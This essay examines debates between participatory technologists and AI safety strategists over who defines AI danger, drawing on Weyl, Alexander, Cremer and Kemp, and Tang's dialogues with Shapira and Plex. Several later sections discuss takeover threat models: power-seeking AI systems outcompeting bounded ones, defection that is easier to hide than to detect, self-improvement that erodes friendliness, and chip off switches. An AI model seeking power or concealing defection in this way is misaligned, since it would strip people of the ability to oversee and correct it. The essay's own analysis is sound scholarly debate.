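Participatory technologists, who want the public to help shape the technology that affects it, have accused longtermists of being a small, like-minded group that decides for everyone what to fear. People who expect an AI catastrophe reply that wide participation would not stop an AI that was trying to take control. This suspicion matters because people give little weight to a published verdict on a dangerous AI system if they distrust whoever reached it.

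### Weyl against the technocrats

*Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (Weyl, 2019) defines technocracy as the view that experts trained in formal methods should make most policy and the public should judge only the results. Weyl finds this view among effective altruists, AI alignment researchers and mechanism designers, who write the rules for auctions and similar systems. He is a mechanism designer himself and says his book *Radical Markets* had the same fault.

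Weyl mainly argues that a formal model always leaves something out, usually something its makers have never experienced. If outsiders can respond only to results, a disaster has to happen before anyone corrects the mistake. He therefore wants designers to make systems "legible", meaning clear enough for outsiders to criticise and adapt, even if this makes them less efficient.

Safety strategists should find this familiar, since they also think it is too late to learn from a disaster if it causes extinction. But Weyl then compares alignment research to asking how to ensure that a "genius dictator" serves the public. Most democrats would refuse to have a dictator at all. He concludes that nobody can solve the alignment problem as researchers have posed it, because no small group can write down everything that matters. He thinks society should instead build institutions that stop any person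 or AI system from holding so much power.

Glen Weyl's comparison of superintelligence to a dictator is a fair criticism of plans to build one all-powerful friendly system. But it misreads strategists who expect somebody to build an all-powerful system regardless of what they say, and who want to prevent that or make it less deadly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Weyl singles out, now argues that nobody should build superintelligence, which is close to rejecting the dictator.

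Weyl also criticised a group founded by Joe Edelman, who later helped to develop moral graphs. Weyl feared that experts in finding people's "true" values would become a "priestly" class, detached from the public. The transcript in which a chatbot turned a Christian's command into a milder values card lends some support to his concern.

### Alexander's reply

In January 2021 the blogger Scott Alexander answered Weyl in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He complained that critics of technocracy always cite Soviet collective farms, the planned city of Brasília and Robert Moses's rebuilding of New York. He added compulsory vaccination, school desegregation and the American interstate highways to the list, all of which officials or judges imposed against strong local opposition. By contrast, the United States left climate change to democratic politics, which in Alexander's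 view let people who thought global warming was a hoax overrule the scientists.

Alexander also defends formal rules as a protection against the people who apply them. An admissions officer can reject Asian applicants one at a time without anyone noticing, but anyone can inspect a formula that gives less weight to mathematics scores. Elections offer similar protection, because counting votes is harder to bias than judging which side has the better supporters.

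His most damaging point is about pandemics. A few months before COVID-19, Weyl had listed biological catastrophes among the "extremely unlikely" risks that preoccupied effective altruists. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, had by then spent almost $50 million on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. A small, unusual group had taken seriously a danger that many others neglected. This doesn't show that the group is right about AI, but it is a good reason not to dismiss a warning because of who gives it.

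In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl admitted that he knew less than his essay implied about the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. He disputed some of the examples, pointing out that desegregation followed decades of community activism. He also said he had no objection to formal mechanisms, only to designers who won't justify them to people who reason differently.

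That narrows their disagreement considerably, since Alexander favors rules that people can inspect and Weyl favors rules that people can understand. Vote counting meets both standards. Community Notes probably meets only Alexander's, because anyone can download its code but few users could explain why a particular note appeared.

Weyl's reply also misreads Tang as having been "repulsed by the rationalist movement". In a later interview on the show Doom Debates, Tang described posting on the rationalists' site LessWrong for more than a decade and taking a philosophy from it.

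Alexander declined to discuss Weyl's section on AI, saying it would be "kinder to everyone" to pass over it. He therefore did not answer the dictator comparison, the part of the essay that matters most for AI safety.

### The critique of autonomous AI

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), the fuller paper on AI that Weyl had promised, appeared that December. It criticises the goal, shared by OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory, of building autonomous systems that match or outperform people. Developers who measure success by what a machine does without human help have a reason to put more resources into the machine and involve fewer people in building it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which had a staff of about 150. By the paper's estimate, this was about as much capital per employee as the Soviet state planning agency directed in 1975.

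Siddarth and colleagues prefer technology that complements people, and cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example. Computers were already better than people at this task, and the results help medical researchers. The group wants many such approaches to develop side by side, "an ecology rather than an eschatology".

The paper called the pursuit of general AI unproductive and doubted that the goal was well defined. That criticism has aged badly, because AI systems have since completed longer and longer tasks without help. The paper's warning about concentration has held up much better. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market among businesses that connect their software to language models.

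The two sides may also disagree about what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) explains why this matters for AI safety. If intelligence is one general ability, a system that keeps improving will eventually surpass people on the same scale. If it consists of many abilities tied to particular settings, harms that AI already causes in courts or workplaces may deserve attention first. Tang does not fit this division, since Tang favours many local systems but also thinks AI might rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability.

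### Who defines the danger

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a similar complaint from inside the field, as researchers at the Oxford and Cambridge centres that study existential risk. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, call the study of global catastrophes "vital". Their target is what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs:

- people should explore becoming something more than human
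- the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being
- the effects of an action on the far future often matter most

These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Nick Bostrom's definition, humanity fails if it never reaches the highest feasible level of technology. A future in which people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress would therefore be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

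Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ possible future people. By that estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save ten million lives on average (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁷). They worry that such reasoning could justify dangerous "exceptional actions" and that security agencies might misuse it.

Cremer and Kemp point out that few people hold these beliefs. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some consequentialists believe in maximising total well-being. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp conclude that it is undemocratic to tie a subject that affects all of humanity to the beliefs of a powerful minority.

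The critics accept that an unrepresentative view can still be correct. Longtermists can add that ignoring people who are not yet born is also a moral choice, and one those people never agreed to. The criticism is strongest when the estimated risk is tiny, because the case for acting rests mostly on future people only when the risk is that small.

Participatory technologists and longtermists disagree partly about values, and better evidence won't settle that part. But Cremer and Kemp's proposal to study the causes of extinction separately from its ethics would help, because people with different values could then use the same risk estimates.

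Cremer and Kemp also accused the field of handling criticism badly. In a forum post about the paper's reception, also titled *Democratising Risk*, they wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish, and that some people feared losing funding. The later record is somewhat better. An anthology on global risk reprinted their paper in 2024, and longtermist organisations helped hold the Seoul workshop on cooperation in 2026.

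Landemore makes the related charge that longtermists see the public only as something to protect. The answer to this charge has been weaker, because AI companies have consulted the public more than longtermist strategists have.

*How AI Fails Us* and Weyl's essay both imply that the fear of superintelligence can also justify concentrated power. The non-proliferation model openly uses it this way, because it leaves the most dangerous systems with a few supervised organisations. Strategists can fairly reply that the power would exist anyway and would be worse without supervision. Those who now want to slow the leading companies are hardly arguing for corporate power, but they would still need a strong authority to enforce the limits.

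### Why strategists doubt participation

Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, told Tang that he liked nearly all of Taiwan's experiments and guessed that they might improve government by about 20%. But he objected that none of them would stop a superintelligent system. If such systems fought over the Earth, he said, good governance would protect an island no better than a hard hat would protect a person in a nuclear war.

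Tang replied that defences would improve along with attacks. In Taiwan, people report new kinds of scam, and an AI system trained on the reports finds similar ones, asks the impersonated celebrity whether an advertisement is genuine, and gets the fakes taken down. This is good evidence about scams, which are frequent and rarely catastrophic, but weak evidence about a catastrophic attack that succeeds the first time.

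Strategists also suspect that a search for consensus favours mild measures. The worry is reasonable, because Polis scores a proposal by multiplying its levels of support in each opinion group. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 90% of one and 40% of the other want to pause AI development, while 75% of each want companies to report accidents. The pause scores only 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4), even though 65% of people want it, while accident reporting scores 0.56 (0.75 × 0.75).

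Tang described a political version of the same difficulty to Shapira. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, a politician who spent heavily on reinforcing cockpit doors could have shown only that "nothing happens". Tang wants safety work to produce visible benefits along the way, such as less polarisation. This is sensible advice for keeping voters' support, but it favours precautions with side benefits, and a halt to AI development may have few. Even so, most Americans in one of the polls that Austin cites favoured a pause.

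Better coordination tools could also help the wrong groups, as Forethought has warned. Software that helps five companies discover that they would all prefer to slow down could as easily help them discover a shared preference for weaker rules or higher prices. Tang agreed in the conversation with Plex that rules for advanced AI must resist manipulation "even by coalitions of otherwise aligned players". Quadratic funding, one of plurality's best-developed mechanisms, does not meet this very demanding standard.

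### Whether many bounded systems can last

Tang and Plex's dialogue, "Symbiogenesis vs. Convergent Consequentialism", gets closest to the main disagreement. In symbiogenesis, one organism absorbs another and the two evolve into a single organism, as happened when the ancestors of mitochondria began living inside larger cells. Tang hopes people and AI systems could combine in a similar way, with many local systems, each loyal to its own community. Convergent consequentialism is the idea that almost any capable system that pursues outcomes will come to seek power, because power helps with nearly every goal.

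Plex expects a mixed world of people and much more capable systems to go badly. Systems that used fewer resources to look after humans would have more to compete with, and would gradually outcompete the others. People might survive inside the winning systems, as mitochondria do inside cells, but as "an unnecessary appendage". If a rule required every system to support 100,000 people, the systems would do so with as few resources as possible.

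This argument depends on how much of their gains the other AI systems spend on people. Suppose 100 systems start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and doubles its resources each year. The other 99 spend half of their gains on people, so they grow by 50% a year. The first system would hold a tenth of all resources after a little over eight years and half after 16. If the others spent a tenth of their gains on people, the first system would need about 90 years to reach half.

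So it matters a great deal how much economic return a bounded system gives up. Tang told Plex that steerable, bounded systems can offer better returns, and that investors would avoid the alternative once everyone knew this. Plex thought companies earn more the less they restrict their AI. Many customers want systems they can control, but plenty of people would also tell an AI to build them a billion-dollar company and let it work out how.

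The calculation also leaves time for the other 99 systems to respond, and Tang and Plex are closer on this point than the title of their dialogue suggests. Both want many agents, with something above them that prevents the worst outcomes. Plex does not insist that one system must rule, and considers the society imagined by the novelist Iain M. Banks, which is run by many powerful AI Minds, a success because the Minds share certain values and would unite against one that turned cruel. Tang accepted that a community that cannot punish an aggressor would lose to it.

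Tang and Plex disagree about whether anyone could build the top layer in time. Tang would start with communities that are good at defence and extend their rules to the larger powers. Plex replied that defection is a matter of degree, and that hiding it is much easier than detecting it. The calculation also assumes that the selfish system's only advantage is faster growth. If it could steal from the others or improve itself suddenly, the others might have weeks instead of years.

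Tang cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out Freon and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as a precedent. Governments set deadlines before the alternatives were ready for large-scale use, which forced companies to develop them. Plex answered that the replacements turned out to be fairly cheap, and that the world has never held back a technology nearly as important economically and strategically as AI. Plex has the stronger argument about how much the world would give up by holding AI back.

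Concentration also weakens Tang's case because thousands of local systems built on three companies' models could share the same hidden flaw, so they would provide much less protection than their number suggests. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that societies are resilient when their parts fail for unrelated reasons. Tang promotes small models that communities run and inspect themselves, but most of the business market has gone to the large suppliers.

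Plex also doubted that a capable system would stay bounded, since becoming more powerful helps with almost any task. Without a general theory of alignment, one generation of AI might accidentally remove what made it friendly when it built the next. Tang thought that people should learn to control today's recommendation algorithms before going any further, and should stop if they could not take the next step safely. Plex called stopping a "win condition". Plex still expected to need a general theory, but afterwards endorsed Tang's work as one of the most useful approaches.

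### Tang on the chance of doom

Shapira asked Tang for a "P(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Tang answered "Not a Number", the error a computer gives for an impossible calculation. Tang treats risk as capability divided by visibility, and thinks researchers can see so little inside current models that they are close to dividing by zero. Tang gave a range of 0% to 100% and would not agree that one in a million was obviously too low. Yet Tang put the chance that nuclear war halves the world's population by 2100 at roughly 50%.

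Someone who refuses to give a probability still has to decide what precautions to take. If they thought every value between 0% and 100% was equally likely, their average estimate would be 50%. Tang called that average "cosmetic", but a government that believed it would take drastic precautions. Shapira guessed that Tang was acting as if the figure were about 10%, which Tang denied.

The difference showed when Shapira asked about building an off switch into AI chips, which the leading countries could use together if development went badly. Tang called this "a defensible policy position, but it's not a probable policy position", arguing that people worried about the ozone layer would have failed if they had begun by demanding an off switch for every refrigerator. Tang would first fund better measurement and AI designs that researchers can inspect more easily. If these showed a risk of 90%,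 Tang expected everybody to cooperate.

Tang's approach relies on learning from small disasters, as the SARS epidemic prepared Taiwan for COVID-19. Shapira accepted that this would work if humanity had a century of second chances. But Tang had also agreed that AI might improve itself very quickly, and Shapira noted that the United States had changed little in the five years since COVID-19 began. Tang's plan is a good one if dangerous AI gives years of smaller warnings, but if the change takes a week, only existing preparations will help, and an off switch would be one of the few that could work in time. Tang ended by conceding that "we're certainly doomed" if humanity refused to adopt safer designs.

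The two also disagree about how much it matters that people take part in working out humanity's values, which no forecast would settle. Shapira saw nothing fundamentally wrong with working out what humanity truly values and installing it in a powerful system from above. Tang objected that even if simulated copies of everyone deliberated for billions of years and found the right answers, living people would find the result alien because they had taken no part in reaching it. For that reason, Tang would accept a slower process. Shapira had no strong preference between the two methods, provided that everyone survived long enough to use one.
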